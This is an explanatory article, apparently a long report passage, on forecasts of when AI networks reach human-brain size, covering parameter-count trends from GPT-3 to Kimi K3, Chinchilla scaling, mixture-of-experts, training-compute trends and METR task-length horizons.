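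The selection rules also made the range look emptier than it was. The dataset omits the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM because a larger version appeared in the same paper. It also omits Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter language model, which did not meet the notability criteria. The shortage of models was probably real, but it was mild and temporary. The gap had already shrunk from one order of magnitude at first to 0.54 orders of magnitude by 2022.

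One possible cause was the way developers divide large models among chips. Eight or sixteen GPUs in a single machine could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Anything larger had to be split across several machines, which required a lot of extra engineering. Once a team had done that work, it made sense to build a model well above that size. But developers who corresponded with the authors did not mention this as a major consideration.

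The authors favoured a simpler explanation, that anyone competing with GPT-3 had to build something of similar size or find a better method. Most models above the gap were notable for setting records in generating English or Chinese text. Those below it were more varied, and included tests of new designs as well as models for Arabic and Japanese. But this explanation predicts a gap after every large jump in size, and there was no gap after Word2Vec.

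Whatever caused the gap, a jump followed by a plateau makes the 0.9 slope a poor basis for a forecast. Suppose the largest model grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, except that a single 100-fold jump comes on top of this in the middle of a four-year period:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₁₀ size | 8.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

A least-squares line through these invented sizes has a slope of 0.9, three times the growth rate in years without a jump. The line reaches 100 trillion parameters in the eighth year, but if the jump never recurs, the models don't reach that size until the fifteenth.

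Large jumps sometimes recur. The paper counts about four tenfold jumps in the history of language models, of which only Word2Vec and GPT-3 came after 2010. A forecaster who expects another can include it, but should estimate when it will happen instead of spreading it evenly over every year.

Splitting the data at the gap does not give a clear answer either, because sorting models by size before fitting a line to their sizes tends to flatten the line. The lower group excludes models above 20 billion parameters, most of which came late in the period and would have raised the slope. The rate of 0.5 is therefore probably too low for models in general. The paper warned that dividing a small sample by both date and size risked overfitting, which means mistaking chance features of the data for a pattern.

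The upper group's lack of growth is less certain for the same reason, but it does not depend on a few unusual designs. Its language models seem to shrink slightly over time because two of the first were very large mixture-of-experts models, and the line is flat without them.

Hardware limits were another reason to expect slower growth. The paper cites an estimate that 3,072 GPUs could train a model with a trillion parameters. Summit, then the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer, had 27,648 GPUs, enough for about 9 trillion parameters at the same ratio. A model with 100 trillion parameters would have needed around 307,000 GPUs, unless developers found other places to store the parameters.

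### A new growth rate, or a move from games to language?

The 2021 article suggests that larger language models may have begun to give better returns, perhaps because of new designs such as the transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models. If so, model size could keep growing fast as long as each increase was worth its cost.

Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, proposed a different explanation in a comment on the article. He said the most expensive AI experiments had moved from vision in 2012–15 to games in 2015–19, and then to language. Game-playing systems have few parameters for the amount of computation they use. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, had fewer parameters than AlexNet, although its training took almost 100,000 times as much computation. Another reader attributed much of this difference to the games AlphaZero played against itself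 during training. With about 800 runs of the network per move and 200 moves per game, each game took about 160,000 runs.

Under Shah's explanation, the largest models would stop growing while laboratories spent their money on games, then grow abruptly when the laboratories turned to language, even if the computing used for the largest experiments rose steadily. A laboratory that moved its budget from a game-playing program to a language model could get a far larger network for the same money, but it could only do this once. After the move, parameter counts would grow no faster than budgets and hardware allowed.

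The timing supports Shah's view. Villalobos and colleagues note that earlier studies had found a similar acceleration in training computation around 2015, three years before the one in model size. They suggest that the delay may reflect the rise of language models, which have many parameters for the computation they use. Shah's view also fits the slowdown in games and the fact that most models above the gap are language models.

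A move of the largest experiments from games to language would not explain why growth in vision models also sped up after 2018, though less than in language. Shah also pointed out that, according to the theory, AlexNet's success in 2012 should have set off a burst of growth in vision models, but it did not. Shah tentatively suggested that this was because researchers kept training on ImageNet, a fixed collection of pictures, which limited how large a network was worth building.

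The two explanations are compatible, since laboratories presumably moved to language partly because large language models worked so well. But they affect the forecast differently, because growth from better returns might have continued, while growth from redirecting budgets could not. The move to language probably accounts for much of the jump to GPT-3's size, so the faster growth in smaller models and in vision is better evidence of a lasting change.

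A central forecast of 2026 is therefore too early for the 2022 data, and 2089 is far too late. The growth rate for models below the gap gives the end of 2032. Sorting by size probably made that rate too low, so a date around 2030 would have been reasonable if growth continued. But Villalobos and colleagues already saw no growth among the largest models, and Epoch AI later predicted less than a tenfold increase over three years, as The Decoder reported.

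## Model sizes since 2020: how the forecasts fared

By December 2026, the largest language model whose developer had published its size was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a thirty-sixth of the 100 trillion that some forecasts expected by 2024. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), according to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026). That is fewer than GPT-3 used in 2020, when it used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token.

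### The published record

The table lists large language models since GPT-3. The figures for Grok-1 come from Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, those for DeepSeek V4 from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, and those for Kimi K2 from its developers' report, *Kimi K2* (2025). OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the table uses figures from Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), an Epoch AI newsletter.

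| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | published |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion | a small fraction | published |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 530 billion | published |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | 540 billion | published |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | unknown | unofficial |
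| March 2024 | Grok-1 | 314 billion | 79 billion | published |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 200 billion | unknown | estimate, within a factor of 2 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 405 billion | published |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | published |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | published |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | published |
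| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | published |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is not much smaller than Kimi K3, with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, according to NVIDIA. The table covers only language models. The 12-trillion-parameter recommendation system in Epoch's 2021 dataset is still larger than any model in it.

From GPT-3 to Kimi K3, total size grew 16-fold in just over six years, or 0.195 orders of magnitude per year. At that rate, size doubles every 18 or 19 months, which is close to the rate Epoch estimated by eye for 2000 to about 2017. This suggests that the fast growth after 2018 was temporary.

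The result again depends on the first model. Google's Switch Transformer is arguably a fairer match for Kimi K3 than GPT-3 is, because it was also a mixture-of-experts model. From Switch Transformer to Kimi K3, the record size grew by only 75% in five and a half years, and at that rate it reaches 100 trillion parameters in 2062. The analyst firm Omdia estimated even slower growth in frontier models, about 5% a year since 2021, after more than hundredfold growth between 2019 and 2021 (BizTechReports, *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up*, 2026).

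All of these rates are far below the steep forecasts. Extending the line through Turchin's five language models gives 100 trillion parameters in spring 2024 and 10 quadrillion by July 2026, about 3,600 times the size of Kimi K3.

Epoch's lines describe typical notable models, so the comparison here is with the median of the 29 language models in Raschka's gallery dated from September to November 2026. The median total size is 428 billion parameters, and the median active size is about 20 billion among the 28 models with an available active count. By then, Epoch's line for all models after 2018 had reached about 400 trillion. The slower line, fitted only to models below 20 billion parameters, had reached about 170 billion, which is between the two medians. The slower line did fairly well, though the comparison is rough because the gallery includes several retrained versions of other models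 and leaves out vision and game-playing systems.

### Why growth left the post-2018 line

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most of any increase in computation should go into a larger model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used about the same computation but had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion training tokens.

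Under the Chinchilla rule, model size grows with the square root of computation. If computation grows a hundredfold, the recommended size grows tenfold, compared with nearly thirtyfold under Kaplan's rule. The switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's caused a sudden drop in recommended size, which was a one-time effect, as Erdil says, but it also lowers the slope of the size trend for as long as developers follow the new rule.

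The rule also suggests that a model with 100 trillion parameters would take a great deal of data and computation to train. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model that used all of its 100 trillion parameters for every token would need 2 quadrillion training tokens, about 130 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Training it would take about 400,000 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.

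The Chinchilla rule minimizes only the computation used in training. After ChatGPT became popular, companies also had to pay to run their models for enormous numbers of users, and a smaller model costs less to run. According to Erdil, this made it worthwhile to train small models on far more text than the rule recommends. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both had 70-billion-parameter versions, but Llama 3's used much more training computation. Kimi K2 was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter. Companies also used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs or internal values of a larger one.

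These methods weakened the case for building larger models. Scientific American reports that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters could score above 60%.

Computation spent on reasoning also favored smaller models. If a model writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for each visible one, the cost per visible token rises elevenfold, and so does the saving from using a smaller model. Erdil estimated that a company could have served a 100-trillion-parameter version of GPT-4 on 2024 hardware for about $3,000 per million output tokens, at 10 to 20 tokens per second. OpenAI was charging $10 per million for GPT-4o, which ran at 100 or more tokens per second, and Moonshot now charges $15 for Kimi K3. Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model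 of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer, since the giant model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person.

### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts designs explain why total counts started rising again after 2024 even though running costs still mattered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. Each layer has eight experts, and a router picks two of them for each token. If s is the number of shared parameters and e the number in one-eighth of the experts, then

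s + 8e = 47 billion
s + 2e = 13 billion

which gives e = 5.7 billion and s = 1.7 billion. Computation per token depends on the 13 billion, but the whole 47 billion have to be in memory.

*Kimi K3* describes a model that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Storing so many experts takes a lot of memory, and in its launch post Kimi (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more chips. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, and a model with 100 trillion parameters would take up 50 terabytes.

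A model's total parameter count can grow while the number of parameters used for each token stays the same. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of A.X K2, a South Korean model, increased the number of experts from 192 to 256 while keeping active parameters at 33 billion. They derived a target for total size from the computation they had available, and chose 256 experts partly because a power of two is easier to divide among chips. The finished model has 688 billion parameters in total. A forecast fitted to total parameters treats such an increase as the same kind of growth as that from GPT-1 to GPT-3, which increased the computation needed for each token.

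The active parameter count is an imperfect measure of a model's size. DeepSeek V3 had fewer than a tenth as many active parameters as Llama 3.1, yet Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes it as the better model, trained with a tenth of the computation. The experts skipped for one token still store information needed for others. A sparse model's useful size is presumably somewhere between its active and total parameter counts, which differ by a factor of 27 for Kimi K3.

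### The missing models

GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI kept secret, as The Decoder notes. Many of the strongest models since then, including Anthropic's and Google's, have no published size. A line fitted to published sizes therefore reflects the leading laboratories until about 2022, and after that mostly companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

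The bias from leaving out models with secret sizes has changed over time. In 2023, GPT-4 was probably more than three times as large as any dense model with a published size, so leaving it out makes growth up to that year look too slow. For 2024, Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, no larger than Llama 3.1. A fit to published sizes therefore misses both the increase in size with GPT-4 and the decrease that followed.

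Elon Musk has been more open than most about the size of xAI's Grok models, but his figures are hard to use. In November 2025, he said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* describes as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That implies 3 trillion for the earlier models, slightly more than Kimi K3. But in June 2026, the model handling Grok's work on X had 0.5 trillion, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), and its successor had 1.5 trillion. Musk has also announced that a 10-trillion-parameter model is in training. Grok 5 was due in early 2026 but was still unreleased on 7 December, when the Chinese outlet 新智元 published *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

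Attempts to estimate the size of closed models from outside have been unreliable. Bojie Li asked models factual questions of increasing obscurity, on the theory that a network needs parameters to store facts. Li fitted a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of size for 89 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, and extended it to closed models. This gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found that Li's code had raised negative scores to zero, which inflated small models' scores and distorted the slope. Nearly a tenth of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

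Li replied with a list of estimates under other reasonable settings, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 6.4 to 40.8 trillion for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. One subset of the questions gave about 163 trillion for Gemini, which would mean that a network had already passed the human synapse count. Li did not believe this figure and conceded that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. The brain forecasts have the same problem, though their horizontal axis is date instead of test score.

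Epoch's current database does include estimates for such models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch labels each entry by confidence, and that the 90% range for a "speculative" entry is a factor of 31 either way. If a forecaster started a line from a speculative size and used the growth rate from GPT-3 to Kimi K3, that range alone would move the crossing date by more than seven years in each direction. The database also now counts a model as notable if it cost over a million dollars to train. Few early networks could qualify that way, so the rule mainly adds large recent models and may steepen any line fitted to the whole period.

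Open-weight models set a lower limit on what companies can build and show which designs developers prefer when running costs matter, but they are no substitute for data on the largest model in existence. Kimi acknowledges that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models. It also says that its own models held the open-weight size record for nine of the previous twelve months, so a trend in that record largely reflects one company's decisions.

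Forecasts are also hard to score when laboratories do not disclose model sizes. In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier sizes would then grow less than tenfold in three years. Without published sizes for those models, nobody outside the laboratories can say with confidence whether the first forecast was right.

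### Counting GPT-3's neurons

The textbook forecast was about neurons, and here the record looks quite different. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with a hidden layer of 49,152 units, so it has

96 × 49,152 = 4,718,592 hidden neurons

The trend line in "Deep Learning" reaches about 2.6 million neurons in 2020. GPT-3 had less than twice that many, which is very close for a forecast made four years earlier.

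Between AlexNet in 2012 and GPT-3 in 2020, the number of neurons rose about sevenfold and the number of parameters about 2,900-fold. Parameters grew much faster because layers became wider, so each neuron had more connections. Each hidden neuron in GPT-3 has 12,288 incoming and 12,288 outgoing connections. Across all hidden neurons, these connections account for 116 billion weights, two-thirds of the model. Most of the remaining weights are in the attention mechanism, which lets each token use information from others.

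But the neurons in these two networks were counted differently. AlexNet's count includes neurons that share weights as separate neurons. GPT-3 also applies the same weights to each token of the text, but its count of 4.7 million includes each hidden unit only once. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, so it had 9.7 billion neurons if counted like an image network. The textbook's line does not reach that size until 2048.

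The textbook's line also fits poorly when each set of shared weights is counted once in both image networks and language models. LeNet-5 then has 258 neurons, and the count grows about 18,000-fold in the 22 years from LeNet-5 to GPT-3, compared with less than 600-fold at the textbook's rate. At the faster rate, networks would reach 86 billion neurons in 2042. The textbook's line did well only because the count includes positions for image networks and ignores them for language models.

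That mixed rule has some merit. An image network computes all its positions at the same time, a little like the separate cells of a retina, while a language model writes tokens one after another with the same units, and reusing a unit does not add to the count. However, a language model does process many tokens at the same time when it reads a prompt. Attention also produces numbers that could be counted as neurons. Counting every weighted sum in GPT-3's layers, except those that compare tokens with one another, gives 10.6 million neurons.

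Mixture-of-experts designs make the count even less definite. A.X K2 has 61 layers, and all but one contain 256 ordinary experts and one shared expert. Each expert has 2,048 hidden units, for a total of about 31.6 million hidden neurons. Only nine experts per layer process any given token, so about 1.1 million neurons are active at a time. The textbook's line is at roughly 16 million for 2026, about half the total and fourteen times the active count. At the textbook's growth rate, networks would reach human size in 2054 starting from A.X K2's total, or in 2065 starting from its active count.

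### The remaining distance

Kimi K3's total parameter count is 1.55 orders of magnitude below 100 trillion, and its active parameter count is 2.98 orders below. The next table shows projections from both counts, starting in July 2026 and using the earlier growth rates in orders of magnitude per year.

| Source of the growth rate | Slope | Original crossing date | From total count | From active count |
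|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin, language models | 1.0 | 2024 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Epoch, all models 2018–2022 | 0.86 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Epoch, models below the gap | 0.45 | 2032 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Turchin, Google's networks | 0.40 | 2024 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Turchin, larger image network | 0.30 | 2034 | 2031 | 2036 |
| Turchin, smaller image network | 0.20 | 2044 | 2034 | 2041 |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 0.195 | | 2034 | never |
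| Epoch, 1952–2018 | 0.09 | 2089 | 2043 | 2058 |

Some dates are earlier than the original ones because the line now starts from the largest published model instead of a typical one, or from a language model instead of an image network.

The steepest growth rates still put the crossing only two or three years away, although forecasts based on them have already failed. Because Turchin's line is so steep, a forecaster who restarted it from the latest record every year would always get a date only a few years away. A near date from such a line should therefore carry little weight until actual growth has matched the line for a while. Model size grew 2.8-fold, or 0.45 orders of magnitude, in the year from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. If that rate continued, the crossing would come in 2030, but the rate comes from a single interval between two models from one company.

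The rate since GPT-3 covers a longer period and gives 2034, which seems the most reasonable of these dates for total parameters. That date depends on developers continuing to add experts that most tokens never use. For active parameters, the line through the same two models slopes downward, so it never reaches 100 trillion.

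## The choice of starting date in trends of training compute and task length

Researchers have also fitted straight lines on a log scale to training compute (the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a system) and to the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. As with network sizes, leaving out the earliest systems makes both lines much steeper. Later data provide some evidence on whether leaving them out also made the forecasts more accurate.

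### Training compute from 2012 to 2017

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of about 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold over this period, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every 18 months would have produced only a 12-fold increase, according to the original text as quoted by the research group AI Impacts.

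A follow-up in 2019 added systems from 1959 to 2012, whose compute had doubled about every two years. OpenAI concluded that a new era began in 2012, and evidence from outside the graph supported this. Few researchers trained networks on GPUs before 2012. Afterwards they used a handful of GPUs at a time, then up to a hundred, and then more as they found better ways to divide the work.

The choice of systems was a weaker point than the compute estimates. OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size in AlexNet's figure would change the doubling time by less than 10%. But Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. OpenAI's appendix also lists recent results that used little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. That work took 15 times as much compute as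 AlexNet, and a line between the two gives a doubling time of 14 or 15 months.

Small differences in doubling time have large effects on a forecast. Five years is 60 months, so growth over five years is

2^(60/3.4) ≈ 205,000-fold at a doubling time of 3.4 months
2^(60/6) = 1,024-fold at a doubling time of 6 months

OpenAI estimated that the largest training runs of the time used hardware costing a few million dollars. Starting from $5 million, and with no change in chip prices or training time, the faster rate would have required about $1 trillion of hardware after five years, which was OpenAI's figure for the world's annual hardware budget. If chip performance per dollar had doubled every 18 months, the hardware would still have cost $100 billion. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon.

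### A larger sample and its outlier rule

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The later doubling time hardly depended on where they put the break, since it was 5.6 months when they started in 2010 and 5.7 months when they started in 2012.

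Sevilla and colleagues left out any system whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for systems published at about the same time. This removed five systems, mostly from fields that were new to machine learning, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. They first picked the outliers by looking at the graph and then set a threshold that would exclude them. They kept unusually large systems because they were interested in the frontier.

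A one-sided rule like this raises the line, and also steepens it if the excluded systems are recent. But the effect here was probably small. Suppose all five excluded systems dated from 2019 and lay three orders of magnitude below the line, and the other 98 systems since 2010 were spread evenly over the period. Putting the five back would lengthen the doubling time from 5.6 months to 5.9.

A second threshold affected the conclusions more. Sevilla and colleagues put systems that used far more compute than others of their time into a separate "large-scale" series, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and whose compute doubled about every ten months. Sorting systems by size can artificially flatten a trend line, as it probably did for the parameter counts below 20 billion. The large-scale threshold rises with the date, so this objection applies less to it. Lowering it to include 32 systems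 instead of 20 lengthened the doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6.

The next table shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of systems. The first row uses only the lowest and highest values of the fitted trends, and the last row is OpenAI's result.

| Systems in the fit | Doubling time (months) | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2022, endpoints only | 13.8 | 20-fold |
| 1952–2009 | 21.3 | 7-fold |
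| 2010–2022 | 5.6 | 1,700-fold |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale only | 9.9 | 67-fold |
| 2012–2017, about 15 systems | 3.4 | 205,000-fold |

### AlphaGo Zero at both ends of a line

AlphaGo Zero helps explain why the last two rows differ so much. Its high training compute made OpenAI's line steeper because it was the final point in that data, but it made the large-scale line flatter because it was one of the first points in that series. Its training cost an estimated $35 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later.

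The same thing happens in the list of record-setting systems. For records since 2016, Sevilla and colleagues give a compute doubling time of 8.5 months in a table and about a year in the text. Removing AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master shortens the doubling time to 7.5 months and raises the number of systems that count as records from seven to nine.

Sevilla and colleagues refitted the period from AlexNet to the end of 2017 with 31 systems and still found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so more data from the same years would not have corrected OpenAI's forecast. For the following four years, the doubling time was 4.5 months. Fitting both periods together gave 5.7 months, longer than either one alone, because the first line ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop. A forecaster who looks only at the slope within each period misses this drop and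 overestimates growth.

Frontier training compute soon fell far below OpenAI's trend line. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis in which Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced an increase of about 550-fold.

The six-month doubling time matched later growth much better. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a web summary of the paper, now refers readers to a later estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, compute doubles every five to six months and grows about 1,000- to 3,000-fold in five years. The growth rate from the large-scale series was therefore too low. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown in that series might be noise.

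### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures what models can do rather than the resources used to train them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes, not how long the model takes.

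They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and a typical long one is eight hours of work to speed up a program for testing trading strategies. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and they fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

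probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If β is 1, the model completes a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

Finally, they plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fitted a straight line by least squares. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days.

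### Why METR added early models

METR's first version of this trend covered only nine models, all from 2023 and 2024, and the horizon doubled about every six months. With only the 2024 models, the doubling time was about three months. Kwa and colleagues decided that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, so they looked for older data. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not do any of the original tasks, which all took at least a minute. The team therefore wrote 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less to measure them.

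They also tested the recent trend by extending the 2023–2025 line, which had a doubling time of 172 days, back to 2019. It agreed with the early models within the margin of error. For example, going back from o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, the line gives GPT-2 a horizon of about half a second, compared with a measured value of two seconds. This is a closer match than in the network-size data, where the later trend often implies less than one neuron in the 1950s.

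Kwa and colleagues also varied the tasks, models, human completion times and statistical settings, and calculated when the horizon would reach one month of work, or 167 hours. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 moved the estimate to 2027, but they had little confidence in that result because it came from only seven models.

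METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the trend in January with 228 tasks. The table gives the doubling times in days.

| Models in the fit | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Changing the tasks had no effect on the long trend but made the trend since 2023 considerably steeper. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The GPT-4 models are at the beginning of the shorter series, where they have high leverage, but nearer the middle of the longer one. METR also kept the old measurements for the three models from before 2023, which limited the effect on the long trend.

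The three rates imply that horizons grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold or 17-fold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mixes them up, giving four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot. The original paper gave seven months, and four months is close to the later figure for models since 2023.

### Errors in the horizons themselves

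The newest points are as uncertain as the oldest. Few of METR's tasks are hard enough to test the latest models, and METR (2026) reported in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to the method of analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. The newest points also have high leverage, so errors in them affect the fitted trend as much as errors in the early ones.

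An error that affects every model equally is less serious, because it moves the line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

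A doubling of task length may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In 2024, the measured horizon rose from about 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 39 for o1, mostly within that range, so the rapid growth in that year's data may overstate the progress. This can't explain the growth since then, when horizons have been well above 30 minutes.

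### Which starting date gave better forecasts

METR has measured enough new models to check the different rates. In the next table, each forecast starts from an existing model and uses the doubling times that METR had found with earlier data. The doubling times are 207 days, 172 days and about three months in the first row, and 196, 131 and 89 days in the second.

| Forecast | Rate since 2019 | Rate since 2023 | Rate from 2024 | Measured |
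|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.5 hours | 1.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 7 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |

In 2025, the rate from 2024 alone was the worst of the three, overestimating GPT-5's horizon by a factor of 1.8. The rate since 2023 underestimated it by a factor of 1.3. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there were reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by that August, but progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than the historical trend.

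In early 2026 the fastest rate came closest, although all three were too low. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so this result alone can't establish that growth was faster, but other evidence also pointed that way. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used.

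Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests forecasts more systematically. It fits eight kinds of curve to METR's data since 2023, using only the models available up to a given date, compares the predictions with later models, and repeats this for successively later dates. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and to all other models gave the best forecasts, better than a single line since 2023.

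This is evidence for discarding older models when predicting new ones, and the reason for the break comes from how developers train models as well as from the graph. The exact growth rate is less certain, since several accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. The models also designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A line fitted to automatically scored software tasks may therefore be a poor guide to other work, whatever the line's starting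 date.

For training compute, dropping the data from before 2010 was clearly right. A line fitted to the whole period since 1952 implies about 20-fold growth in five years, far below what happened. But using only 2012–2017 made the forecast much too high, and using only the largest systems since late 2015 made it too low. The useful series started where the trend changed for a known reason, and it still covered twelve years.

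The steep METR trend also has a known cause, but it covers a much shorter period. The short period matters little for a forecast a few months ahead, where the three rates in the second row of the table give results only three hours apart. The results diverge over longer periods, and extrapolating from Opus 4.5 gives a one-month horizon in summer 2028, September 2027 or February 2027, depending on the rate.

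## What human size means and whether it matters

The forecasts so far differ mainly in their slopes and starting points. Nearly all of them use 86 billion neurons or 100 trillion synapses as the target. Both numbers are uncertain, and there are reasonable arguments for quite different targets. It is also unclear what would follow if a network reached any of these targets.

### How far the target moves the date

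In the crossing-date formula, a new target changes only the logarithm, so the date moves by log₁₀(new target / old target) / b, where b is the slope. Since the doubling time is 0.301 / b, this is the same as

shift = doubling time × log₂(new target / old target)

Every doubling of the target delays the crossing by one doubling time, wherever the line starts.

The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons. A forecaster who thinks that only the cortex matters for intelligence would use that as the target. At the 2.4-year doubling time in "Deep Learning", the shift is

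2.4 × log₂(16 / 86) = 2.4 × (−2.43) = −5.8 years

and the crossing moves from 2056 to 2050.

For synapses, the usual range is 100 to 500 trillion, a difference of 2.32 doublings. The delay depends on the growth rate:

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Delay if the target is 500 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Turchin, language models | 3.6 months | 8 months |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 18.5 months | 3.6 years |
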